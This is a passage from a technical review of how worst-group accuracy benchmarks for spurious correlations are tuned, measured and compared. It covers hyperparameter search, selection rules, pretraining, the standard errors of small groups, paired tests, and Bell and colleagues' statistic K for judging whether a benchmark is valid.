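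A strong penalty on large parameter values does not by itself explain the highest ERM score. The best ERM setting that Idrissi and colleagues found has a penalty of 0.1 and a batch size of 128 (the number of images per training step). The strong-penalty model of Sagawa and colleagues has the same two values and scored 37.8%. The main known differences are that Idrissi and colleagues used a learning rate ten times as high and chose when to stop by worst-group validation accuracy, on average after about 40 epochs. Sagawa and colleagues had set each learning rate to the highest value at which training stayed stable, so perhaps training at the higher rate was erratic and the labelled validation images made it possible to stop when worst-group accuracy was high.

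Finding such a setting takes a wide search. Idrissi and colleagues' grid for ERM on CelebA had 105 combinations of learning rate, penalty and batch size. Their five best ERM runs all used a penalty of 0.1 and a batch size of 128, a pairing found in only three of the combinations. Sixteen random draws from the grid would miss all three about 60% of the time, and 50 draws about 20%. Yang and colleagues ran 16 trials per method, and for image networks their general search covered the learning rate and batch size but not the penalty. This may be why their ERM model reached only 62.6% even when they selected it on the test set.

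A small hyperparameter search can hurt one method more than another. For class reweighting on CivilComments, the best run by Idrissi and colleagues scored 68.3% and the fifth best scored 52.6%. For group DRO, the best and fifth-best runs differed by less than 2 points on every dataset.

Giving every method the same number of trials also tunes some methods less thoroughly than others. JTT's two extra settings expand its CelebA grid to 1,890 combinations, so fifty trials can cover less than 3% of it, compared with almost half of ERM's grid. This may partly explain JTT's low CelebA score in that study.

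### Attribute labels in the validation set

Methods such as JTT train without attribute labels, but they still depend on those labels if the developer uses worst-group validation accuracy to choose settings and decide when to stop training.

Idrissi and colleagues measured how much this matters by selecting models on average validation accuracy instead. The table shows worst-group test accuracy averaged over CelebA, Waterbirds, MultiNLI and CivilComments.

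| Method | Attribute labels in training | Selected by worst group | Selected by average accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 73.5% | 57.9% | 15.6 |
| JTT | No | 74.1% | 54.4% | 19.7 |
| Class reweighting | No | 76.2% | 63.1% | 13.1 |
| Class subsampling | No | 69.6% | 45.2% | 24.4 |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 78.4% | 61.2% | 17.2 |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 78.8% | 68.4% | 10.4 |
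| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5% | 65.6% | 14.9 |

ERM with a labelled validation set beats every method without one, even those that had attribute labels for the whole training set. The ranking also changes, with group subsampling overtaking group DRO and JTT falling below ERM.

The make-up of the validation set also matters. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation set, so 133 of its 1,199 images show waterbirds on land. At the training set's proportions, only 14 would, and one image would change that group's accuracy by 7 points. They warn that tuning on a skewed validation set would probably be "more challenging and noisy". CelebA's validation set is skewed in this way, with only 182 blond men.

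### Selecting by the worst class

Selecting models by average accuracy works particularly badly, so the accuracy losses above overstate the need for attribute labels. Yang and colleagues compared selection rules that use only the class labels. For each trained model, they picked a stopping point with each rule and measured how far worst-group test accuracy at that point fell below the best at any stopping point. The table gives the mean shortfall in percentage points over many models.

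| Rule applied to validation data | CelebA | CheXpert | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | 5.0 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Highest balanced accuracy | 4.4 | 1.3 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| Highest AUROC | 12.2 | 10.4 | 8.2 | 4.4 |
| Highest average accuracy | 18.6 | 30.9 | 13.7 | 3.7 |

These losses are not directly comparable with those of Idrissi and colleagues, who chose the settings as well as the stopping point and compared the result with selection on validation data. The losses also vary widely between models, with a standard deviation of 24.9 points for average accuracy on CheXpert.

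An invented example shows why worst-class accuracy does so much better. Suppose a developer can stop training at any of three points, with CelebA's usual group shares:

| Stopping point | Women, not blond | Men, not blond | Women, blond | Men, blond | Average | Worst class | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 99% | 86% | 41% | 95.3% | 83% | 41% |
| B | 90% | 97% | 94% | 75% | 93.3% | 93% | 75% |
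| C | 91% | 96% | 92% | 85% | 93.1% | 92% | 85% |

Selecting by average accuracy leads to A, because most people in the data aren't blond. Selecting by worst-class accuracy leads to B, because blond people are the worst class at A. The model usually improves on blond men too when it predicts "blond" more often. But men make up only 6% of the blond validation images, so their further improvement at C barely changes worst-class accuracy, and only selecting by worst-group accuracy leads to C.

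On CheXpert, the worst group's accuracy is only about 5 points below the average for its class, so selecting a model by worst-class accuracy works nearly as well as selecting by worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, accuracy differs much more between groups within the blond class, so selecting by worst-class accuracy loses more worst-group accuracy. On MultiNLI, the classes are equally common, so even selecting by average accuracy loses little. Selecting by AUROC does poorly partly because AUROC ignores the decision threshold, which causes much of the gap.

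LaBonte and colleagues found further support for worst-class selection. When they chose among class-balancing methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, worst-class accuracy and worst-group accuracy led to the same choice each time. But they chose among only a few methods and mixing ratios, which is easier than choosing among 50 settings and dozens of stopping points.

Selecting models by worst-class accuracy is a mild form of class balancing, because it favours models that do about equally well on every label. An ERM baseline selected this way is therefore stronger than one selected by average accuracy, even though both are trained identically.

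### What pretraining contributes

Most networks in these comparisons are first pretrained on a much larger dataset, where they learn general features such as shapes and textures. Izmailov and colleagues applied DFR to each network to separate the quality of its features from the way its last layer uses them. They fitted ten new last layers, each to a different group-balanced subset of the validation data, and averaged them.

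Retraining the last layer alone raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 44.0% to 89.4% on CelebA, from 67.5% to 72.6% on MultiNLI, and from 61.0% to 78.8% on CivilComments with the four coarse groups. Izmailov and colleagues found that once all models had a new last layer, no robust training method beat ERM by more than 1 or 2 points on any dataset. This suggests that group DRO's earlier lead did not come from learning better features. Yang and colleagues object that this holds only for some kinds of shift, since they found small gains from balancing the features on datasets with attribute imbalance.

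Izmailov and colleagues also trained 78 models on CelebA with different architectures and pretraining. The highest worst-group accuracy from plain ERM was 51%, far below the 79.7% that Idrissi and colleagues got by tuning a single ResNet-50. When Izmailov and colleagues trained new last layers for the 78 models, the best reached 92.2%. Models with higher average accuracy also tended to do better on the worst group, but the trend was clear only after this step. A better network can therefore have better features without scoring higher, because ERM still weights those features to suit the larger groups.

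A network can learn some of these features without training on the benchmark. A large network that had not been trained on CelebA reached 88.3% when only a new last layer was fitted to the data, about the same as group DRO in the original experiments. On Waterbirds, an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 88.2% in the same way. Izmailov and colleagues therefore advise against using Waterbirds as the main measure of how well a method learns features.

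Yang and colleagues report consistent gains from larger pretraining datasets. Their detailed results for ERM, with no attribute labels, are less uniform:

| Network | Pretraining data | CheXpert | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million labelled images | 59.2% | 67.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 14 million labelled images | 45.3% | 74.5% |
| Vision transformer | 1.2 million labelled images | 40.4% | 49.4% |
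| Vision transformer | 14 million labelled images | 47.5% | 69.9% |
| Vision transformer | 3.6 billion images with hashtags | 52.5% | 82.7% |
| Vision transformer | 2.3 billion images with captions | 49.2% | 45.2% |

On Waterbirds, both networks improved greatly with pretraining on more labelled images, perhaps because the larger collections contain more birds. But more images don't always help, since the transformer pretrained on billions of captioned images did worse than the one pretrained on 1.2 million labelled ones.

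On CheXpert, the ResNet-50 scored 14 points lower with more pretraining data, but that may not be a real effect. The benchmark's main results give 41.7% for what appears to be the same network, pretraining and selection rule that scored 59.2% here. If separate runs can differ by 17 points, the table doesn't show whether more pretraining helps on chest X-rays.

Yang and colleagues tested five pretrained language models on CivilComments. BERT, the usual choice, scored 65.6% with ERM. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but was pretrained on far more text, scored 61.0%, and GPT-2 scored only 14.7%. A training method's benchmark score can therefore depend heavily on the language model it starts from.

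### Larger networks need balanced classes

LaBonte and colleagues tested pretrained networks with 3.4 million to about 100 million parameters. With a suitable form of class balancing, larger networks had higher worst-group accuracy. The gain was up to 12 points among networks that fitted their training data perfectly and up to 40 points among those that did not. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable form, larger networks had the same or lower worst-group accuracy, and the drop was largest on CivilComments.

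Class balancing helps explain why earlier studies disagreed about network size. LaBonte and colleagues cite one study in which wider networks did worse on the rare groups of CelebA and Waterbirds, and another in which larger pretrained networks did no harm. Neither study balanced the classes. When they repeated the second study's Waterbirds experiment with balanced classes, increasing network size helped much more. On CelebA, balancing raised the scores of ResNets of every size but did not change how scores varied with size. ConvNeXt-V2, a newer type of network, did improve with size on CelebA, so the benefit also depends on the architecture.

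### Vision-language and large language models

Work from 2026 on such models still finds gaps for blond men in CelebA and for demographic groups in CivilComments, where Cetinkaya and colleagues report 59.7% accuracy for the worst group. These results don't establish how large the gap is in the strongest models of late 2026.

Scores for such models are also hard to compare with older scores. If a model classifies hair colour without training on CelebA, its developer has no penalty or stopping point to tune, but can still try different prompts and keep the best. Choosing the prompt on validation images with attribute labels would use those labels just as tuning JTT does. MultiNLI has been public since 2017, so a large language model's pretraining data may include some of the test pairs, and a high score could then partly reflect memorisation.

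### When two published scores are comparable

A difference between two scores can be attributed to the training method only if the other conditions match:

- **Data and groups.** Both studies need the same split, labels and group definitions. Even this can be hard to check. LaBonte and colleagues list Idrissi and colleagues among those who use the four coarse CivilComments groups, but Idrissi and colleagues mention these groups only for training group DRO.
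- **Starting network.** The architecture and pretraining data should be the same.
- **Search.** Each method, including ERM, needs a comparable chance to find good settings. That means similar ranges for the penalty, learning rate and training length, and more trials for methods with more settings.
- **Selection.** Both studies should choose the settings and stopping point by the same rule, with the same attribute labels available, and never on the test set.
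- **Use of validation data.** Retraining the last layer uses validation examples to fit the model, while most other methods use them only for selection.

The scores also need to come from enough runs and test examples to distinguish a real difference from chance. By these criteria, the 86.9% for group DRO and the 79.7% for ERM from Idrissi and colleagues are broadly comparable with each other, but neither is comparable with the 41.1% from Sagawa and colleagues.

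## How precisely the worst group is measured

Chance affects a worst-group score in two ways. The test set is a sample, so another sample of blond men would give a different accuracy. Training is also partly random, so a second run of the same method produces a slightly different model.

### Standard errors of small groups

If a model has true accuracy $p$ on a group, and the test set contains $n$ independent examples from it, the measured accuracy has a standard error of

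$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured accuracy. Halving its width requires four times as many examples. The table applies the formula to the smallest test group in each dataset, using accuracies typical of the better methods.

| Smallest group | Test examples | Accuracy | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
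| CelebA, blond men | 180 | 87% | 2.5 points | ± 5 points |
| CheXpert, smallest of 12 groups | about 100 | 75% | 4.3 points | ± 8 points |
| CivilComments, toxic comments on other religions | 520 | 70% | 2.0 points | ± 4 points |
| MultiNLI, entailments with a listed word | about 910 | 78% | 1.4 points | ± 3 points |

The CelebA and CivilComments counts are exact. The MultiNLI and CheXpert counts are estimates based on the assumption that the worst group is as common in the test set as in training. For CheXpert, that means 0.3% of the 33,419 test images.

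Some researchers make the test groups even smaller. *HSFM* adds a version of CelebA with two rare groups, blond men and non-blond women, and tests on 100 images per group. At 85% accuracy, the interval is then 7 points either way.

### Why the lowest score is too low

Suppose a model is truly 80% accurate on two groups, and chance makes each measured accuracy either 76% or 84% with equal probability. Each group's measured accuracy averages 80%, but the lower of the two averages 78%. This is because the lower one is 76% whenever at least one group is unlucky, which happens in three of the four possible outcomes.

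With more groups, the lowest measured accuracy is more likely to be far below the true value by chance. If all groups have the same true accuracy and independent errors of the same size, the lowest measured accuracy averages 1.0 standard errors below the true value for four groups, 1.6 for 12 and 1.8 for 16. With 100 test examples per group and a true accuracy of 80%, worst-group accuracy would average about 76% for four groups and about 73% for 12 or 16.

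The bias is smaller when one group is clearly worse than the rest, because that group will nearly always have the lowest score. The measured worst-group accuracy of an ERM model with 41% accuracy on blond men therefore has almost no bias. If a better method has a true accuracy of 88% on both blond men and blond women, its measured worst-group accuracy will average about 87%. Measured worst-group accuracy therefore slightly understates the gains of methods that make the groups more equal.

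On CheXpert, chance may account for most of the apparent difference between demographic groups. With ERM, the worst group's accuracy was about 5 points below the average for X-rays without a finding. If the true accuracy on these X-rays were 55% for all six combinations of race and sex, the lowest measured group accuracy would still be about 4 points below that on average. This estimate assumes the groups had 100, 120, 550, 550, 1,000 and 1,000 test images, which are guesses that fit the known total and the size of the smallest group.

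One way to avoid the bias is to identify the worst group on validation data and report that group's accuracy on the test data. This gives an unbiased estimate for the chosen group, although another group's accuracy may be slightly lower.

### Correcting measures of disparity

The same problem affects measures of how much accuracy differs between groups. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) examined six such measures, including the difference between the best and worst groups, and found that all of them exaggerate the true disparity. Even a model that is equally accurate on every group will appear to be more accurate on some than on others.

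They propose a correction for the variance between groups. If $Y_k$ is the measured accuracy on group $k$, $n_k$ its number of test examples and $K$ the number of groups, the corrected variance is

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_k (Y_k-\bar Y)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \frac{Y_k(1-Y_k)}{n_k}$$

where $\bar Y$ is the mean of the group accuracies. The first term is the observed variance. The second is the average squared standard error, which is the part that chance is expected to contribute. If the result is negative, Lum and colleagues set it to zero.

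Suppose a model scores 84%, 80%, 76% and 72% on four groups of 100 examples each. The observed variance is 26.7 squared points, and chance contributes about 17.0. Subtracting this leaves 9.7, so the estimated standard deviation between groups is 3.1 points, compared with 5.2 without this correction.

A confidence interval for this variance needs a second correction. The usual method is the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test data with replacement and recomputes the variance each time. The observed accuracies already contain chance errors, and resampling adds more, so Lum and colleagues subtract almost twice as much from each bootstrap result as in the first correction. They simulated 100 groups of 50 people, with a true accuracy of 80% in every group. Intervals meant to contain the true variance 95% of the time contained it 99.7% of the time with both corrections, and never with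 only the first or with none.

The correction can change a conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained a model to predict from US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Its true positive rate seemed to differ between racial groups and between age groups, but the intervals included zero once the correction was applied.

This method estimates the spread between groups, so it can't correct worst-group accuracy. A paper could report the corrected spread alongside worst-group accuracy.

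### What the plus-or-minus figures cover

Most published plus-or-minus figures measure only the variation between training runs. Idrissi and colleagues state that theirs reflect data shuffling and subsampling and the random starting values of the last layer. Every run uses the same test images, so the figures don't show how much the score would change with other images.

The standard deviation over training runs can be much smaller than the standard error from the test set. Wang and colleagues report 89.3 ± 0.5% for ProME on CelebA, where 0.5 is the standard deviation over three runs. That accuracy is measured on 180 photographs, which gives a test-set standard error of 2.3 points. Their table also lists a competing method, GSR, at 92.9 ± 0.0% on Waterbirds, although that accuracy is still uncertain because the test set is finite.

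A reported 95% confidence interval may leave out sampling error in the test set. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) computes its intervals as 1.96 times the standard deviation over runs, divided by the square root of the number of runs, which is five for CelebA. For group DRO's 86.9 ± 1.1% in the study by Idrissi and colleagues, this formula gives an interval of ±1 point, compared with ±5 points from the test set alone.

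If the score is an average over $R$ runs, the two errors combine approximately as

$$\text{SE}_{\text{total}} \approx \sqrt{\text{SE}_{\text{test}}^2 + \frac{s_{\text{run}}^2}{R}}$$

where $s_{\text{run}}$ is the standard deviation between runs. For group DRO, the total is 2.6 points, of which the test set alone would give 2.5, so further runs would hardly help. For JTT, whose CelebA scores varied by 7.7 points between runs, the total is 4.7 points and both sources matter.

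Significance tests can have the same limitation. Idrissi and colleagues tested whether the differences between methods were larger than the variation across five runs. A significant result means new runs would probably show a similar difference on the same test set, but they might not on a new one.

### Several X-rays of one patient

The binomial formula assumes independent examples. But two X-rays of the same patient often show the same illness or pacemaker, so a model that misreads one will often misread the other. The second X-ray therefore adds less information than one from a new patient.

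If each patient has $m$ images, and $\rho$ is the correlation between errors on images of the same patient, $n$ images are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With three images per patient and a correlation of 0.5, 100 images are worth 50, and the interval is 1.4 times as wide.

Resampling patients works even when they have different numbers of images and the correlation isn't known in advance. The researcher draws patients at random with replacement, includes all of each drawn patient's images, and recomputes the group's accuracy. The standard deviation of that accuracy over about 1,000 repetitions is the standard error. Resampling individual images would treat four similar X-rays of one person as if they came from four people, which would make the interval too narrow.

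The CheXpert test set that Lotfinia and colleagues used has about three images per patient. When they shuffled race among patients, a sound test at the 5% level should have found a significant difference about 5% of the time.

| Measure | Significant when resampling patients | Significant when treating images as independent |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 6.2% | 13.3% |
| Sensitivity | 6.5% | 20.7% |
| False positive rate | 5.2% | 52.0% |

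Resampling patients typically made the difference expected by chance in the real groups 1.4 times as large for sensitivity and 2.1 times as large for the false positive rate. If the same factors applied to CheXpert's smallest group, its interval would widen from 8 points either way to between 12 and 18. The increase is probably smaller in SubpopBench, because its test set seems to contain a random 15% of the images and so has fewer repeat images per patient.

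CelebA has the same problem because it has about twenty photographs per celebrity. If the 180 photographs of blond men showed 60 men three times each, and errors on photographs of the same man had a correlation of 0.5, the interval would be 7 points either way instead of 5. Researchers should therefore resample by person in CelebA too.

### Comparing two methods on the same examples

Two models tested on the same photographs tend to misclassify the same ones. Much of the sampling error from the test set therefore cancels in the difference between their scores, so a paired test, which compares the models example by example, can detect smaller differences than two separate confidence intervals can.

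Suppose model A labels 161 of the 180 blond men correctly and model B labels 157, a difference of 2.2 points. If only A is right on 8 photographs and only B on 4, the models are both right or both wrong on the other 168. The standard error of the difference is then 1.9 points, compared with 3.4 if the models were tested on separate sets of 180 blond men. The difference is still not significant, because two equally accurate models would split the 12 photographs at least as unevenly as 8 to 4 about 39% of the time.

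On CelebA, one model has to get at least six more blond men right than another, or 3.3 points, before a two-sided test can be significant at the 5% level. Five disagreements aren't enough even if they all favour the same model, because five coin tosses all land the same way 6% of the time. Six do so 3% of the time. ProME's lead over GSR on CelebA, 89.3% against 87.0%, is about four photographs.

If the models disagreed as often as in this example, detecting a true 2-point difference four times out of five would take about 1,300 photographs of blond men. CelebA has 1,749 across its three splits, and most of them are needed for training.

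A paired bootstrap can compare two methods' worst-group accuracy even when their worst groups differ. Each repetition draws the same patients or examples for both methods, finds each method's worst group, and records the difference in accuracy between those groups. If each method has several runs, the researcher can resample the runs as well. The paper should also report how many examples and people each group contains, so that readers can judge the precision.

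Papers that make many comparisons also need to correct for them. If a researcher compared ERM with 19 other methods on 12 datasets, as SubpopBench's results allow, about 11 of the 228 differences would be significant at the 5% level even if all the methods were equally good. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Lotfinia and colleagues use the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results.

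### A two-point gain on CivilComments

Cetinkaya and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 59.7% for their method of combining eight language models, 2.0 points higher than group DRO achieves with the same models. In a paired bootstrap, group DRO matched or beat their method in fewer than 1% of 1,000 resamples, which is good evidence that the difference is not due to which comments happened to be in the test set.

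The worst group in CivilComments consists of all comments that mention White people, toxic or not. The bootstrap standard deviation of its accuracy is 0.7 points, which implies that it has roughly 5,000 comments. CelebA's worst group has only 180 photographs, so a 2-point gain can be significant in CivilComments when it would not be in CelebA.

The bootstrap leaves out some sources of error. It draws comments individually, although comments on the same news article may be related, so the true uncertainty could be larger. It also keeps each method's fitted weights fixed, so it doesn't test whether the gain would remain after refitting on different training data. Cetinkaya and colleagues did not correct for comparing their method with five others on two measures. A Bonferroni correction for ten comparisons would require a fraction below 0.5%, and they state only that each fraction was below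 1%.

The choice of competitor matters more, because one of the eight models, Phi-3.5-mini, has a worst-group accuracy of 58.6% on its own, higher than group DRO's score for the whole ensemble. The gain over the best alternative is therefore 1.1 points, and Cetinkaya and colleagues did not test whether that difference is significant.

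## Whether the benchmarks rank methods alike

A developer who picks a training method from a published table usually wants to use it on other data. That makes sense only if methods that do well on one dataset tend to do well on others. Bell and colleagues checked this with the worst-group accuracies that Yang and colleagues published for SubpopBench. For each pair of datasets, they calculated the correlation (Pearson's r, from −1 to 1) between the methods' scores on one dataset and their scores on the other.

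Agreement between the benchmarks was often weak. Scores on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with scores on CelebA and were negatively correlated with scores on NICO++, a dataset of photographs of objects, plants and animals in six kinds of setting, such as grass or water. DFR, which retrains only a network's last layer, had the highest score on Waterbirds (91.0%) and the second lowest on NICO++ (23.7%). The methods' scores were about equally spread out on both datasets, so the disagreement can't be due to scores bunching near a maximum on one of them.

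A single method can change the correlation between two benchmarks a lot. Calculated from the published scores of 19 methods, the correlation between Waterbirds and NICO++ is −0.15, but 0.18 without DFR. For Waterbirds and CelebA it is 0.38, but 0.70 without MMD, which scored only 24.4% on CelebA. DFR probably scored low on NICO++ because balancing the groups left it with too few examples of each. The dataset's 60 class labels and six settings make 360 groups, and at least one has no training images. When DFR had no attribute labels and balanced the 60 class labels instead, it scored 38.0%, the highest of any method.

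Bell and colleagues found similar disagreement in the published WILDS results. But Yang and colleagues count only four methods in that comparison, too few for a meaningful correlation.

### Agreement among the four main datasets

Rank correlations compare only the order of the methods, so one extreme score has less effect. The table shows these correlations for the four main datasets, calculated from the SubpopBench scores with attribute labels.

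| Pair of datasets | All 19 methods | Ten methods that lead on three datasets |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert and CivilComments | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| CelebA and CheXpert | 0.80 | −0.03 |
| CelebA and CivilComments | 0.78 | −0.23 |
| MultiNLI and CivilComments | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| MultiNLI and CheXpert | 0.42 | −0.13 |
| MultiNLI and CelebA | 0.39 | −0.03 |

CelebA, CheXpert and CivilComments rank all 19 methods similarly, and the same ten methods are the top ten on each. Nine of the ten, including group DRO, group resampling and DFR, rebalance the groups in some way. The tenth, LISA, blends pairs of training examples that differ in either label or attribute. All three datasets have a rare label, so it makes sense that rebalancing helps on each. MultiNLI has equally common labels and a rare attribute, and its ranking is less similar to the others.

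The three datasets' rankings barely agree among the ten leading methods. The datasets therefore give consistent evidence that rebalancing beats ERM, but little evidence about which form of rebalancing is best. Most new methods compete with these ten, so a narrow win on CelebA hardly predicts a win on CheXpert.

### How much of the disagreement is chance

Two datasets could measure exactly the same ability and still produce different rankings, because the scores contain chance errors. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the shares of the variation in scores that reflect real differences between methods, then

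$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

If chance accounts for half of the variation in scores on each dataset, even perfect underlying agreement between two datasets would produce a correlation of only 0.5. Bell and colleagues don't estimate how much of the variation comes from chance, but their results suggest that chance matters.

Citybirds is a near-copy of Waterbirds that replaces the water and land backgrounds with urban and rural scenes. LISA was the best method on Waterbirds, with 87.0% against 86.7% for group reweighting. On Citybirds, group reweighting was best, with 90.5% against 88.5% for LISA. Since the best method can change between two such similar datasets, a change between two very different datasets is weak evidence that they measure different things.

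The best method can also differ between studies of the same dataset. Bell and colleagues retrained the methods on eight SubpopBench datasets and got the same best method as the published SubpopBench scores only on CelebA and MultiNLI. Both teams tried 16 random combinations of settings for each method, so part of the difference may come from which ones they tried.

NICO++ is probably the noisiest case. Bell and colleagues' scores on it include 33.33%, 35.56% and 37.78%, which are 2.22 points apart. If the worst group had 15 test images, an average over three runs would move in steps of that size, and one more correct image in one run could put one method ahead of another. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* describes a similar problem in model selection. Its results for several methods fluctuated between datasets, most likely because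 the validation data had only two examples per minority group.

### Three criteria for a benchmark

Bell and colleagues take the disagreement as a sign that some benchmarks are not valid measures of how well a method handles spurious correlations. They propose three criteria for a valid benchmark.

The first requirement is that ERM fails on some group, since otherwise there is nothing to fix. The measure is the standard deviation of ERM's accuracy across groups. ImageNetBG, a set of photographs meant to test reliance on backgrounds, does not meet this requirement because the standard deviation there is only 0.65 points.

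The second requirement is that different methods get different scores. They measure this by the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods, which they acknowledge depends heavily on a few bad results. For MultiNLI, the standard deviation is 10.9 points in their own runs but 3.3 in the published SubpopBench scores.

The third criterion, convergent validity, comes from measurement theory. Two benchmarks should rank methods similarly only if they measure similar things, and in that case they should do so. Testing this requires a way to measure how similar two benchmarks are.

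### The statistic K

Bell and colleagues compare benchmarks by how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation. They train one model with ERM and another with each example weighted by the inverse of its group's size, then compare how well the two predict the labels of the worst test group:

$$K = \log \frac{P(Y_{\text{worst}} \mid X_{\text{worst}}, M_{\text{reweighted}})}{P(Y_{\text{worst}} \mid X_{\text{worst}}, M_{\text{ERM}})}$$

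Here $X_{\text{worst}}$ and $Y_{\text{worst}}$ are the inputs and true labels of that group. K is positive if the reweighted model gives the true labels a higher probability than the ERM model does, and zero if reweighting makes no difference.

The reported values are too small to be totals over whole groups, so they are probably averages per example. If so, and if the logarithms are natural, CelebA's K of 2.39 would mean that reweighting makes the correct label about 11 times as probable for a typical blond man. MultiNLI's K of −0.15 would mean that reweighting makes the correct label slightly less probable.

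Unlike mutual information, K is also meant to depend on how easily a model can detect the attribute and how hard the label is to learn. It behaved as intended in most of Bell and colleagues' checks. It rose when they strengthened the correlation in Waterbirds and CelebA or added noise to the birds in Waterbirds, and fell when they added noise to the Waterbirds backgrounds. It was 1.32 for both Waterbirds and Citybirds. Using group DRO instead of the reweighted model gave almost the same values (r = 0.97), and changing the learning rate or batch size made little difference. But K became less reliable when they randomly changed some attribute labels, which matters for datasets with annotation errors.

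| Dataset | K | Spread of ERM across groups | Spread across methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |

For the last column, Bell and colleagues plotted each dataset's correlation with every other valid candidate against the difference in K between the two, then fitted a straight line. CelebA's 0.34 means that its correlation with another dataset falls by about 0.34 for each unit of difference in K. MultiNLI fails the third criterion because its line is nearly flat, so datasets with a similar K correlate with it no more strongly than the rest do.

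### Problems with the MultiNLI and CheXpert results

The evidence against MultiNLI is weaker than it looks in the table. K depends on the model used to compute it, and Bell and colleagues used ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text. The two networks were pretrained differently and may differ in how confident they are when wrong, so the same K may not mean the same difficulty. Bell and colleagues say that K can't be compared between the two networks, and they leave CivilComments out of a later test for this reason. Yet their result for MultiNLI compares it with all the other datasets, most of which contain images. CivilComments is the only other text dataset, and comparing MultiNLI with it alone can't show a trend.

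The rank correlations above, which don't use K, still suggest that MultiNLI ranks methods differently. Bell and colleagues say they are criticising MultiNLI's use as a test of spurious correlation, not the dataset itself.

CheXpert has a K of 1.35, slightly higher than that of Waterbirds, although race and sex barely correlate with its label. Weighting the groups equally also balances the labels, and this balancing accounts for nearly all of the benefit of weighting on CheXpert. K therefore appears to measure class imbalance there rather than difficulty due to a spurious correlation.

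Replacing the ERM model in the formula with one trained on balanced classes would separate the two. The revised K should be near zero for CheXpert and stay clearly positive for CelebA. The first criterion has the same weakness, because a rare label in any dataset can produce a large spread in ERM's group accuracies.

### Choosing a method by the most similar benchmark

Bell and colleagues suggest that a developer with a new dataset compute its K, find the valid benchmark with the closest K, and use the method that did best on that benchmark.

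They tested this by treating each of eight datasets in turn as the new one. Besides the datasets already described, the eight included Colored MNIST (handwritten digits with misleading colours), MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors) and Dollar Street (household objects from different parts of the world). They compared the result with two simpler choices, group DRO, which had the best average over all benchmarks, and group resampling, which had the best average over the valid ones.

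| New dataset | Closest benchmark | Its best method | Group resampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CheXpert | 87.4% | 85.4% | 87.2% |
| CheXpert | Citybirds | 74.0% | 74.2% | 71.8% |
| Citybirds | Waterbirds | 88.5% | 88.2% | 89.5% |
| Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | 71.1% | 71.0% | 70.8% |
| MetaShift | Colored MNIST | 72.3% | 80.0% | 75.9% |
| NICO++ | MetaShift | 35.6% | 35.6% | 33.3% |
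| Waterbirds | Citybirds | 86.7% | 85.6% | 84.8% |
| Dollar Street | NICO++ | 59.3% | 58.8% | 58.7% |
| Mean | | 71.8% | 72.3% | 71.5% |

Bell and colleagues count the closest-benchmark rule as best on five of the eight datasets. One of the five, NICO++, is a tie with group resampling, which the rule picked there. On the other four, the rule beat the better of the two alternatives by 0.1 to 1.1 points, but on MetaShift it lost by 7.7 points. Always using group resampling would have worked slightly better on average. With eight datasets and differences this small, the test doesn't show that K helps to choose a method.

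Computing K also requires attribute labels, both to train the reweighted model and to identify the worst group. A developer who has those labels could instead compare group resampling, group DRO and a few other methods directly on validation data. Computing K takes only two training runs, so it could still save time if training is slow. Bell and colleagues' other recommendation is easier to follow. They found that group DRO, group resampling, group reweighting and a method that retrains only the classifier had consistently high scores across benchmarks, so any of them is a reasonable first choice.

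### Later tests of the same idea

In *OOD-Chameleon*, Jiang and Teney (2024) tested on a larger scale whether a dataset's properties predict which method works best. They resampled datasets such as CelebA and CivilComments into many small training sets, each with a chosen size, label balance, attribute balance and correlation strength. They trained models on these sets with ERM, group DRO, oversampling, undersampling and a method that adjusts the model's scores for group size. They then trained a separate network to predict which methods would come within 5 points of the lowest worst-group error.

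On new tasks, including some from MultiNLI, using the network to choose a method gave significantly lower error than using any one method throughout. This is better evidence that some of the disagreement between benchmarks is systematic than the eight-dataset test provides. Unlike K, the approach needs no training run on the new dataset, although its main form still needs attribute labels. It is also not guaranteed to work on shifts unlike those in its training sets.

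Jiang and Teney measure the strength of a spurious correlation by the share of training examples in which the attribute alone would give the right label, with 50% meaning no correlation. Labeling every woman "blond" and every man "not blond" would be right for 55% of CelebA's training examples, while the equivalent share in Waterbirds is 95%. By this measure CelebA has only a mild spurious correlation, and the imbalance between its labels is larger. But K is higher for CelebA than for Waterbirds, so which benchmark a developer considers "most similar" can depend on the measure they use.

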